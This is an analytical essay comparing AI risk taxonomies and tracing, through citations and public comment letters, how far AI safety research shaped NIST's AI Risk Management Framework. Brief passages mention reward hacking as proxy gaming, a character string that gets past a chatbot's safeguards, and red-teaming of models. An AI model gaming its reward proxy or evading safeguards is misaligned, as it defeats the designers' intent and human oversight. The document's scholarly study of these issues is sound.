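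The 2025 definitions divide problems differently from DeepMind's earlier work. In the gridworlds, an agent that ran into lava had a robustness problem and an agent that pushed a box into a corner had a specification problem. By the 2025 definitions both were making mistakes, because neither knew that it was doing anything its designers would dislike. The newer scheme is also harder to apply after an incident, because an investigator has to find out what the system knew to tell misalignment from a mistake, whereas the gridworlds rule involves comparing two scoring functions.

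Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, raise another problem with treating misuse and misalignment as separate categories. A system that reliably does what people want can also do it for people who want to cause a catastrophe. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle alignment doesn't have to. A company that scored the two risks separately in a risk register might record progress on misalignment without noticing that the same work had increased the risk of misuse.

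### Which research problems remain unsolved

Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mainly for machine-learning researchers who wanted to know what to work on. They divided the field into four:

- Robustness is about withstanding hazards, including attackers and rare, extreme events. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign, but also has to ignore one printed on a shirt.
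- Monitoring is about identifying hazards. Researchers might build tools that flag malicious users, find hidden functions in a model, or make its stated confidence accurate, so that rain follows 70% of the time when it predicts a 70% chance.
- Alignment is about giving systems objectives that reflect human values, many of which are hard to define or measure.
- Systemic safety is about reducing hazards in the surroundings where people use AI, such as insecure computers or badly informed leaders.

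"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives several reasons for starting safety work early. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. It also gives the example of the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security, so others had to patch it for decades.

The list partly updated "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five years of hindsight. Large models had begun to acquire abilities nobody had trained them for. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, could do some arithmetic, which gave researchers a new reason to inspect models for unexpected skills. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two papers and finds that the earlier one focused more directly on alignment and robustness, while the later one widened the field to include monitoring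 and systemic safety.

Monitoring covers much of what DeepMind called assurance, since both are meant to help people understand a system and know when to override it, but monitoring also includes watching the users. Systemic safety is narrower than its name suggests. Hendrycks and his three co-authors worried about competition between companies, but the systemic safety projects they proposed were technical, such as using machine learning to find software vulnerabilities or improve political forecasts. They supported policy work but left it to others. They therefore gave the race to the bottom that concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe as a reason for the research, but it was hardly part of what they proposed to study.

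The boundary between robustness and alignment has since moved. In 2021 reward hacking was classed under alignment and called "proxy gaming". In the later textbook, Hendrycks puts it in the section on robustness, beside adversarial examples. The proxy, the measurable stand-in that designers reward, is often itself a neural network, and a system that searches for errors in it behaves much like an attacker, so part of the remedy is to make the proxy more robust. A reader who learned the word "robustness" from the textbook would understand it to include much of what DeepMind and CSET called specification.

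### Who is harmed, and how

While CSET was preparing its explainers, another group at DeepMind was working on a scheme that shared few headings with the three-part split. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. Its 23 authors drew on computer science, linguistics, the social sciences, AI ethics and news reports.

| Area | Example |
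|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model writes as if every family had a father, a mother and a child |
| Information hazards | A model reveals private details from its training data |
| Misinformation harms | A model gives bad medical advice |
| Malicious uses | A criminal uses a model to write personalised scams |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A user trusts a chatbot too much because it seems human |
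| Automation, access and environmental harms | Automation makes some jobs worse |

They started from each harm and traced it to its origin. A privacy leak, for instance, begins with private information in the training data, so one remedy is to clean the data, but a developer can also limit who uses the model. They were wary of treating each harm alone, because a remedy for one may aggravate another. For example, measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups. Such side effects are hard to see in a scheme that has a single heading for safety and doesn't cover who benefits from it.

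Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as already observed or only anticipated, and left out any that depended on abilities several years away, including superintelligence. They also left out most harms from building a model, such as poor working conditions for data labelers. In a shorter version for a 2022 conference, they kept the 21 risks and six areas but changed some of the names. The first area became "discrimination, hate speech and exclusion", and the last became "environmental and socioeconomic harms".

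"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) uses different criteria to define its six risk areas. It defines "malicious uses" by the person responsible and "misinformation harms" by what reaches the victim, so a scam that relies on false information fits both.

In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) gave even more weight to the victim's perspective. They compared earlier taxonomies and concluded that these tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases, and mostly serve practitioners and governments. Their own taxonomy had nine main categories and 69 subcategories. More than 25 volunteers developed it from a public collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues. They tested drafts by having several people classify the same incidents, and rewrote definitions where the answers differed.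 They wanted members of the public to be able to recognise and report harms, which would be difficult with a category like "distributional shift".

### What properties a trustworthy system has

Governments more often began with a list of good qualities. The OECD's AI Principles of May 2019 have five headings: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, accountability, and "robustness, security and safety". Under the last, AI systems should work appropriately throughout their life and pose no unreasonable safety risk, in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Under the 2019 text, organisations should also manage risks continuously and keep records that let people trace a system's decisions.

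The OECD principle combines risks that researchers had separated. It covers accidents and misuse in the same sentence, and it doesn't distinguish failures that begin with a wrong objective from those that begin with an unfamiliar input. This makes it easier for governments with different laws to agree on the text, but an engineer learns little from it about what to fix. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. DeepMind had classified that kind of control as assurance.

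President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, near the end of his first term. It set nine principles for the federal government's own use of AI outside defence and national security, so that the public would trust that use and agencies would feel able to expand it. AI should be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
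- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

The fourth principle mentions resilience against "adversarial manipulation", which belongs to robustness in the three-part split. The order covers the two halves of DeepMind's assurance category in separate principles. The principle that systems be "understandable" covers the first half, and the principle on regular monitoring covers the second by including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. None of the nine principles directly addresses whether a system's objective matches what its designers want, although the monitoring principle refers to results inconsistent with a system's intended use.

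The European High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements are also mostly desirable properties. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the group's guidelines, the OECD principles and the executive order inspired NIST's 2021 draft taxonomy.

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists neutral features that a designer might choose, such as whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether an operator can interrupt it. Running without a reset can help a system detect long-term patterns, but it also gives the system more time to drift from its design. The researchers hoped that developers would use the list to prevent problems. They excluded malicious and careless use, including errors caused by a mistranslated manual.

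### Hazards that belong to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, wanted safety engineers to include factors such as a mistranslated manual in their analyses. In the 2000s she developed an approach that treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers using older methods usually look for the part that broke and the chain of failures that followed. Leveson argued that in complex systems an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

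One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software took this to mean that the craft had landed, as its requirements implied it should, and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software each worked as intended, and the error was in how they interacted.

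Leveson's method of analysis has four steps. For the Uber crash it would go roughly as follows.

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a pedestrian's death, and the hazard is a car too close to someone to stop in time.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. It would include the driving software, the brakes, the human operator behind the wheel, the engineers, and the managers who set their targets.
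3. Look for unsafe commands. A command can be dangerous because it is given, because it is missing, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. In this case the software gave no command for emergency braking.
4. Ask how that could happen. The engineers had disabled the command and relied on the operator to brake, but according to US crash investigators the system was not designed to alert the operator.

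The analysis leads to a specific requirement that a car unable to brake in an emergency must warn someone who can. It also covers managers and incentives without a separate category for them. But analysts have to repeat the work for each system and each use. This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which might help with both homework and chemotherapy doses, than for a car, which has a fairly definite set of hazards.

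AI safety researchers have taken up this tradition only in part. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Leveson on the importance of safety culture, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* compares safety research to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer of protection has holes and several layers together stop most hazards. In the textbook, Hendrycks groups the Swiss cheese model with the older models of component failure and discusses systemic models separately.

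Safety engineers also use the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the argument is only about safety, they often call it a safety case. British regulators did much to establish the practice. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Operators then had to show why their platforms were safe, whereas before they could point to a list of rules they had followed. Assurance in this engineering sense means making such an argument, usually to someone outside the company.

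An assurance case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Uber's main claim might have been that its car was safe enough to test on public roads with a trained operator. One of the smaller claims would then have been that the operator would brake in time whenever the software didn't. Someone would have had to produce evidence for that, and a reviewer could have asked how the operator would know when to brake.

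*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two safety cases for misuse. In the first, the developer uses test results to argue that the model can't cause the harm. In the second, the model can cause the harm, but the developer argues that its safeguards are good enough, citing a team of testers' determined attempts to get round them. The DeepMind team acknowledged that researchers still don't know how to turn the difficulty of breaking a safeguard into an estimate of overall risk.

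Leveson has been a prominent critic of safety cases. She points out that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An official review found a similar problem with the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Supporters reply that reviewers should be independent and should look for reasons why the argument might be wrong. That probably helps, but only if the reviewers have enough time and access.

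### Why the schemes do not merge

The table shows what each scheme takes as its unit and where the Uber crash would go.

| Scheme | Unit | The Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part split | A model, its objective and its operators | Assurance, as a failure of oversight |
| Brundage and colleagues | An attacker and a target | Outside the scheme, because nobody meant harm |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | A person, a system or the incentives around them | Structural |
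| Hendrycks and colleagues | A source of catastrophe | Race and organisational risks, but on too small a scale |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | The intent and knowledge of a user or an AI system | Unclear, because leaving the brake on would have prevented it |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | An open research problem | No clear place, because the car could already have braked |
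| Weidinger and colleagues | A harm to people or society from a language model | Outside the scheme |
| OECD principle | A property of a system | Safety |
| Executive Order 13960 | A federal agency's use of AI | Outside the order, because Uber is a company |
| Leveson's approach | A whole system of controls, including the organisation | A missing command and a missing warning |
| Assurance case | One system in one stated use | An unsupported claim about the operator |

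These categories can't be neatly merged into one complete list of AI risks, because entries that look like different risks often describe the same one. Suppose a user finds an odd string of characters that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and has it write racist abuse to send to a neighbour. This is misuse if classified by what the user did, a robustness failure if classified by what went wrong in the model, and toxicity if classified by the harm to the neighbour. A merged list would count this one incident as three risks. Deleting two of the entries would not help, because each suggests a different response: banning the user, fixing the safeguard, or supporting the neighbour.

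Keeping the schemes separate and classifying each risk several times works better, as Slattery and colleagues did by coding risks once by cause and once by area of harm. A crosswalk, a table that matches the terms of one framework to those of another, calls for the same caution. A blank cell may mean that a risk was overlooked in the second framework, or only that the framework was written to answer a different question.

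The difference in units also affects which of a taxonomy's terms a government could use in a list of properties. "Robustness" fits easily because people already describe systems as robust. "Assurance" needs rewording, perhaps as "understandable" and "possible to switch off". "Specification" is the hardest to adapt because no everyday adjective describes a system whose objective matches its designers' intentions. AI researchers use "aligned" for this, but in 2020 the word was still jargon. An official who valued all three categories equally could easily have written a list in which only robustness was recognisable.

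## What the citation records show

In October 2021, fifteen months before the AI RMF, NIST published a nine-page draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk*. If NIST's staff had started from the researchers' schemes, this paper would be the most likely place to cite one. None of its 17 numbered references is to DeepMind, CSET, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Brundage and colleagues, or Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

### The 17 references of 2021

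Five of the references are NIST reports: one on trust, one on adversarial machine learning, two on explainability and one on bias. The text never cites the trust and adversarial machine learning reports by number, so a source can be on the list without supporting any specific claim.

Another three are works by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for mathematical methods of telling causes from correlations. NIST cites them under accuracy, because a model can fit its training data well without capturing what caused the patterns in it. For example, a hospital's model might learn that patients tend to die soon after a chaplain visits them. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to treat them.

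Several references come from social science. For robustness, NIST cites William Trochim's textbook on research methods and borrows his "gradient of similarity", the idea that a result is more likely to hold in a new setting the more that setting resembles the one where researchers gathered their data. A model trained at one city hospital should therefore work better at another city hospital than at a rural clinic. AI safety researchers had described much the same problem as distributional shift, but a drafter who knew Trochim's book did not need their work to address it.

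On safety, NIST cites two papers about the expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. One examines whether panel members' seating positions affect their votes. NIST uses the papers to make the point that experts decide whether a drug or device is safe, and that other people can influence them. It then suggests Leveson's definition of safety as a possible basis for the first measurements. The drafters therefore drew on medical regulation and systems engineering in discussing safety.

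The engineer David Broniatowski wrote or co-wrote six of the 17. His subjects range from flexible system design to the FDA panels, and he also worked on both of NIST's explainability reports. A cluster like this often means the person helped write the text that cites them. It also makes the missing citations a little less informative, since the list may reflect one scholar's reading more than a survey of the field.

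We can infer almost nothing from the absence of two of the taxonomies. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had come out only the month before, and Weidinger and colleagues published theirs two months later. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was five years old by then, DeepMind's three-part split was three years old, and CSET's overview had been available for seven months.

The draft's three footnotes point to the OECD's AI Principles, the Ethics Guidelines of the European High-Level Expert Group, and Executive Order 13960. NIST first uses these documents to identify sources of risk and ends with a table that matches its own categories to theirs. So the drafters did look for earlier schemes, and all the ones they chose for comparison came from official bodies. The footnotes are better evidence than the missing citations because they show whom NIST treated as its peers.

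### Standards in the AI RMF

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has no reference list. NIST names its sources in the text, and most of them are international standards, OECD publications, US government documents or its own reports. It takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness, safety and resilience all from a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

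The discussion of trustworthiness no longer cites Pearl, Trochim or Leveson. It still cites three of the 17 references from 2021, in their final versions. All three are NIST reports, the two on explainability and the one on bias.

None of the researchers' taxonomies appears in the framework's chapters on risk and trustworthiness or in its appendices. But NIST had decided from the start that the framework should use existing standards, so a drafter who had read both DeepMind's post and the ISO vocabulary would still have had a good reason to cite only ISO. The missing citation is therefore weaker evidence against influence here than in the 2021 draft.

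NIST openly borrows one classification, the OECD's division of AI systems and the activities around them into dimensions such as data, model and context of use. NIST changed this scheme slightly and used it to show who is involved at each stage of a system's life. The scheme helps an organisation work out who should manage a risk, but it doesn't sort the risks themselves.

### The reading lists in the Playbook

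NIST put most of its references to research in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework with suggestions for applying it. NIST (2022) announced the first complete version on 30 March 2023. Each entry covers one of the framework's outcomes and ends with a short reading list.

None of the AI safety taxonomies is among the eight references in the safety entry of NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook about testing and measurement. Two of the references are public databases of AI incidents, and a third is a paper on how to index such incidents. Two concern chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. One of these is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. The other three are a tutorial on safe and reliable machine learning, a paper on automatic checks for a model's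 errors, and a collection of resources for running machine-learning systems.

The entry on explainability has fifteen references, including a 2019 article in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. CSET gave officials similar advice in 2021, but its paper on interpretability is not among the references. NIST evidently had access to the idea from the research literature.

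Some work by AI safety researchers does appear in the Playbook:

- For choosing methods of measurement, NIST cites two 2022 papers from Anthropic. One is about using language models to write tests, and the other is about red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output.
- For understanding an organisation's goals, NIST's *Map* cites a 2020 article on values and alignment by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind.
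- For documenting an AI system's business value, it cites the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published after a conference in 2017.

NIST doesn't use any of these to sort risks. For identifying harms, both *Map* and *Measure* cite a framework by Harini Suresh and John Guttag that traces each harm to the stage of machine learning where it begins, such as data collection or deployment. The framework is a full taxonomy, but it comes mainly from research on bias and fairness.

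Fairness research also covers some of what AI safety researchers call specification. NIST lists two references under the heading "problem formulation", which concerns how people turn a loose aim into something a model can predict. One is *Problem Formulation and Fairness* by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas. Amazon's recruiting tool would be a reasonable example of either idea. A NIST official could have learned to worry about badly chosen objectives without encountering DeepMind's use of the word "specification".

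The most frequently cited sources are more bureaucratic. A 2021 accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, appears under most entries in *Measure*. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, written for banks, appears in at least four entries across *Map* and *Measure*. In the part on governance, NIST also cites a handbook on model risk from another bank regulator. Banks had relied on statistical models for decades and had rules for checking them well before anyone published a taxonomy of AI safety.

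NIST's source lists are harder to interpret than numbered references because they come at the end of each entry and aren't tied to particular sentences. The heading is often the only clue to what a source supports. NIST also adds to the lists over time. The entry on security, for example, now includes a paper from 2024, which can't have influenced a text that NIST completed in 2023.

### Weidinger and colleagues in the generative AI profile

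NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a profile that applies the AI RMF to generative AI. Its 104 references include only one of the researchers' taxonomies, the 2021 report on language models by Weidinger and colleagues, which is listed along with the shorter version they published in 2022. NIST also lists a 2023 paper about evaluating generative AI. DeepMind researchers led all three.

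NIST links to work by Weidinger and colleagues on pages about particular harms. It links to the 2021 report on the page about false and dangerous content, the 2022 version on pages about privacy and intellectual property, and the 2023 paper on a page about disinformation. The profile lists twelve risks, but NIST cites no source for the list as a whole. It credits public feedback and the members of a working group. The citations show that NIST used Weidinger and colleagues' work as evidence about individual risks, but not whether their taxonomy also affected which risks made the list.

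NIST's page about privacy also links to two taxonomies, one of harms from algorithmic systems and one of AI privacy risks. Both are newer than the three-part split and, like the work of Weidinger and colleagues, start from the effects on people.

The list also includes a 2024 CSET explainer on how language models predict the next word. NIST links to it on the page about confabulation, its term for confidently stated but false model output. So at least one person working on the profile knew of CSET's explainers by then, but used them to learn how the technology works. The list does not include the explainers on robustness, assurance and specification.

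DeepMind's 2018 post and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are also missing from the profile's 104 references. The profile's scope may explain their absence, which would otherwise be stronger evidence against influence than absence from a list of 17. NIST covered only risks with existing empirical evidence and excluded speculative ones. "Concrete Problems" uses a hypothetical cleaning robot as its example, so NIST had little reason to cite it as evidence about chatbots and image generators.

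### Categories and examples

A citation that supplies a category is much stronger evidence of influence than one that supplies an example. If NIST had taken "robustness, specification and assurance" from DeepMind, that three-part split would have shaped the rest of the framework. A link to a paper about privacy leaks supports one paragraph, and NIST could cite a different one without changing anything else.

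NIST's generative AI profile credits an outside source for only one scheme that sorts all twelve of its risks, and it does so in a footnote. There, NIST suggests, as one possibility, that organisations group the risks into malfunctions, misuse by people, and wider effects on society. NIST derived this grouping "in part" from the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government published in May 2024. The groups overlap so much that data privacy is in all three. Still, this is the closest that the citations in these American documents come to a scheme from AI safety research, and it reached NIST through a report that governments had commissioned.

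That report is missing from the profile's 104 references. The 2021 draft also leaves sources out of its numbered list, citing the OECD, the EU guidelines and the executive order in footnotes instead. Someone who checked only the reference list of either document would have missed the sources of its categories.

*Safety and Robustness*, a research text by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, also omits DeepMind's post from its bibliography, although it credits the post in a footnote. The text divides the field into seven groups, adapted from a 2019 overview by Huáscar Espinoza and others. The footnote names three similar schemes that the groups follow: a map of research by the Future of Life Institute, a body of knowledge from the York programme on autonomous systems, and DeepMind's post.

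Even this acknowledged borrowing was selective. One of the seven groups, "specification and modelling", covers descriptions of needs, designs and systems in operation, which is close to DeepMind's distinction between ideal, design and revealed specifications. Another, "process assurance and certification", uses "assurance" in an engineering sense, to mean showing that developers followed sound procedures. DeepMind counted monitoring a running system as assurance, but here it has its own group. Writers can therefore cite a taxonomy without keeping its definitions.

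### Results by document

| Document | References | Taxonomies cited | What they are cited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, draft taxonomy of AI risk, 2021 | 17, plus 3 footnotes | None by researchers; the OECD principles, EU guidelines and Executive Order 13960 in footnotes | Categories |
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0, 2023 | No list; sources in the text | None by researchers in the chapters on risk and trustworthiness; an OECD classification of AI systems | Stages and participants in a system's life |
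| NIST, Playbook: *Map* and *Measure* | Separate list for each entry | None under safety (8 references) or explainability (15); Suresh and Guttag under harms | Identifying harms |
| NIST, Playbook: *Govern* and *Manage* | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| NIST, generative AI profile, 2024 | 104, plus footnotes | Weidinger and colleagues; taxonomies of algorithmic harms and privacy risks | Examples of particular harms |
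| | | Interim International Scientific Report, in a footnote | An optional grouping |
| NIST, report on adversarial machine learning | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| EU: Ethics Guidelines, 2019; impact assessment for the AI Act; General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| UK: Turing Institute guide, 2019; paper on frontier AI capabilities and risks, 2023 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
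| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Any document marked "Not checked" may cite one or more of the taxonomies, so the table supports conclusions about NIST but not about the EU or the UK. The Turing Institute's guide would be particularly useful to check, because *Safety and Robustness* lists it in a bibliography alongside "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

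### Citation databases

The table also has no counts from Overton or OpenAlex, or from studies that use them. Overton is a commercial database that collects policy documents and matches their references to research papers. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of scholarly works and the citations between them. Searching them could find citations in documents that nobody thought to check, but raw counts from either would need careful interpretation.

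Overton counts publications by think tanks, as well as governments, as policy documents. When CSET credits DeepMind's three categories in its paper on AI accidents, Overton could record that as a policy citation even though no government official was involved. A taxonomy that circulated only among Washington think tanks might therefore look influential in government.

Repetition can also inflate a count. Three of the profile's 104 references are by Weidinger and colleagues, but two of those are versions of the same taxonomy. Ten of the 104 are NIST's own publications, and six of those are entries for the AI RMF or separate parts of it.

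Other citations are easy to miss. DeepMind published the three-part split as a blog post, and catalogues of scholarly works cover blog posts poorly. NIST credits its categories in footnotes, which software that reads only reference lists would overlook. The profile also mistakenly lists *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* under "Stanford, S.", although its first author is Shibani Santurkar, who was at Stanford University. A program that relies on authors' names might miss this citation, though one that matches titles would probably find it.

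If a search found no citations of the three-part split, that would therefore be weak evidence until someone had checked the footnotes by hand. Any citations it did find would need checking too, because readers can't tell from the count alone whether an official borrowed a category or an example.

### Laws, standards and second-hand sources

The AI Act has recitals that explain its purpose, but no bibliography. Executive Order 13960 doesn't cite research either. For the Act, the best substitute is the impact assessment in which the European Commission set out the evidence for its proposal. But it covers only the April 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council changed the text a great deal before it became law, and the assessment can't show where those changes came from.

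Common terms also spread without citations. An official who asks for "robust" AI doesn't need to cite a source for the word. People are less likely to cite a term's source as the term becomes better established, so a very successful taxonomy could leave fewer citations than a moderately successful one.

When officials do cite a source, it may be an intermediary. NIST credits the ISO vocabulary for its definition of robustness, but a committee wrote that definition, and readers can't tell which member proposed the wording or what that person had read. Finding out whether AI safety researchers had any part in it would require tracing the committee's sources. The optional grouping in the generative AI profile raises the same problem. It resembles the division into misuse, accidents and structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed in 2019, but NIST's footnote cites only the international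 report.

The American record may also become harder to examine. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, as NIST notes in the online edition. If NIST makes similar cuts to the Playbook, some of the sources on fairness may disappear, and anyone who repeats these counts will need archived copies.

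## What drafting records show: comments, advisers and shared authors

NIST published most of the comments it received while drafting the AI RMF. They show who asked for what, and when, so readers can compare the requests with the framework released in January 2023. Several people told NIST about the three-part split. CSET, which had done the most to publicise it in Washington, didn't mention it in either of its letters about the 2022 drafts.

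### CSET's letters

CSET (2022) sent its first letter on 29 April, six weeks after the first draft. It mainly asked NIST to clarify its terms by defining words such as "harm" and "stakeholder", and by separating people whom an AI system affects directly from those it affects only indirectly. It also asked NIST to explain why AI poses risks to society as a whole, and suggested that this is because one faulty system can do society-wide harm if it is deployed widely enough.

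CSET objected that NIST's definitions of explainability and interpretability were hard to understand and differed from usage in machine learning. Researchers in that field mostly call a system explainable if it can give reasons for its outputs, and interpretable if people can understand its internal processes. NIST did not adopt this usage. In its final text, explainability refers to the mechanisms inside a system and interpretability to what its output means, which is close to the reverse.

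One of CSET's requests was close to what DeepMind meant by assurance. The draft called for organisations to implement plans for overriding an AI system or taking it out of service. CSET wanted them to demonstrate that they could do it, and compared this to holding a fire drill instead of just having an evacuation plan. The final text still calls for plans rather than a demonstration.

In its second letter, dated 29 September, CSET (2022) listed improvements that matched its recommendations. NIST had said more about who the framework was for, defined risk to include "positive" risk, and discussed the difficulties of managing AI risks. It had also explained the order of the framework's four main functions and who should carry them out. These changes make the framework easier to use but don't affect how NIST sorts risks. CSET said only that the changes were "aligned with" its recommendations,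 not that it had caused them. CSET had based several of its April requests on discussions at NIST workshops, so NIST had already heard some of them from other people.

When CSET joined a NIST consortium on AI safety in February 2024, it said its staff had "consistently advised NIST" on the framework. The two letters support this. CSET had access to NIST throughout 2022 and used that access to improve NIST's categories rather than replace them.

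### Who told NIST about the three-part split

DeepMind itself defined specification, robustness and assurance in a note in its *Request for Information* (2021), its September reply to NIST's first call for comments. It added that CSET had recently used them to describe possible accidents. But it offered this three-part split only as an example of how its own researchers think about safety risks. It advised NIST to build on the OECD's principles and the work of the standards body ISO, and NIST largely did. A year later, in *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, DeepMind welcomed NIST's new list of seven characteristics because it was closer to the OECD's approach, and did not mention the split again.

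Two other replies from September 2021 pointed NIST to the same literature. Englander and Wang (2021), with two colleagues, urged NIST to approach AI safety researchers, including those at CSET and Anthropic, and to use CSET's report on AI accidents. They also described the specification problem without using the word "specification". Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for definitions of safety and CSET's explainers as summaries for a broad audience.

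The reference list of NIST's October 2021 draft taxonomy includes none of these works, although NIST had received DeepMind's definitions about a month earlier. The drafters may have read the definitions too late to use them, or not at all, but it is harder to argue that the draft omitted the split because nobody had told NIST about it.

The most direct proposal came in April 2022 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, criticised NIST's taxonomy as incomplete and highlighted DeepMind's as an alternative. They cited CSET's explainer to show that DeepMind's taxonomy had gained some popularity. The explainer therefore reached NIST as an argument for that taxonomy, but through another organisation.

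Schuett and Anderljung also asked NIST to add two headings. One was "Misuse/Abuse", since a language model could write fake news and a drug discovery system could identify new toxins. The other was "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", or alternatively "Specification". The name "Specification" would have made the influence of AI safety research easy to see, but none of the seven characteristics in the final framework is called alignment or specification.

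### Requests for alignment

In its *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft* (2022), OpenAI made almost the same request as GovAI. It asked NIST to include "alignment with human values and intentions" among its guiding principles, because alignment failures could become more serious as systems become more powerful. OpenAI cited "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for a discussion of the risks, but did not propose that paper's four areas or any other taxonomy.

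The Federation of American Scientists commented on the second draft and suggested renaming the safety section "Safety & Value Alignment". GovAI and OpenAI had wanted to put alignment under guiding principles, but by then NIST had abolished those as a separate class.

These letters may not express independent opinions. While preparing comments on the first draft, Barrett, who led the Berkeley group, offered on an online forum to discuss them with anyone in AI safety or governance who was writing their own. This is not improper, and industry associations coordinate in the same way. But three letters with similar wording could come from one conversation, so counting letters could overstate how many people had the idea independently.

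Google's *Request for Information* (2022), a response to the first draft, supported a voluntary and flexible framework. Google later sent line-by-line edits to the second draft.

Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, do not appear in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) or *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. These lists are incomplete. DeepMind is missing from the first, although it said it had sent feedback on that draft. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, did, however, sign Berkeley's comments on both drafts as a doctoral student.

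More AI safety groups commented on the generative AI profile. NIST (2024) lists submissions from OpenAI, GovAI, Berkeley, Apollo Research, METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others. Anthropic, Google, CSET and the Center for AI Safety are again absent. However, CSET had joined the consortium a few months earlier, and advice given at its meetings may not appear in any public letter.

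### Berkeley and catastrophic risk

In September 2021, Barrett and colleagues in the Berkeley group used their own classification when they asked NIST to look at three kinds of risk to society: threats to democracy and security, damage to people's rights and wellbeing, and global catastrophes. The last kind covered harm to large numbers of people from accidents, misuse or unintended effects of AI. They also wanted the framework to encourage organisations to consider avoiding some systems altogether.

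NIST's concept paper of December 2021 mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". AI safety researchers, who use this language, had written to NIST three months earlier. The first draft of the framework, in March 2022, had no such passage.

On 28 April 2022, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues asked NIST in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) to restore the passage, in full if necessary. Schuett and Anderljung made the same request a day later. Both groups pointed out that NIST's older guide to risk assessment, for information systems in general, already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

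In its second draft that August, NIST wrote that if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the risks have been reduced enough. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked NIST to keep this statement. The final framework includes a version of it, but not the earlier wording about aligning powerful systems.

The order of events is consistent with the researchers having persuaded NIST, but also with other explanations. NIST had used the word "catastrophic" in its own guidance years before any of these letters, and the August sentence does not copy either group's proposed wording. Berkeley's separate request about avoiding unacceptable systems, or a comment from someone else, might have influenced that sentence.

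The Berkeley researchers also drafted detailed advice on catastrophic risk that NIST could insert into its framework, assuming the agency might not have the staff to write it (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*). They thought this was worth doing even though the framework was voluntary, because a court or an insurer might later expect a developer to have followed it.

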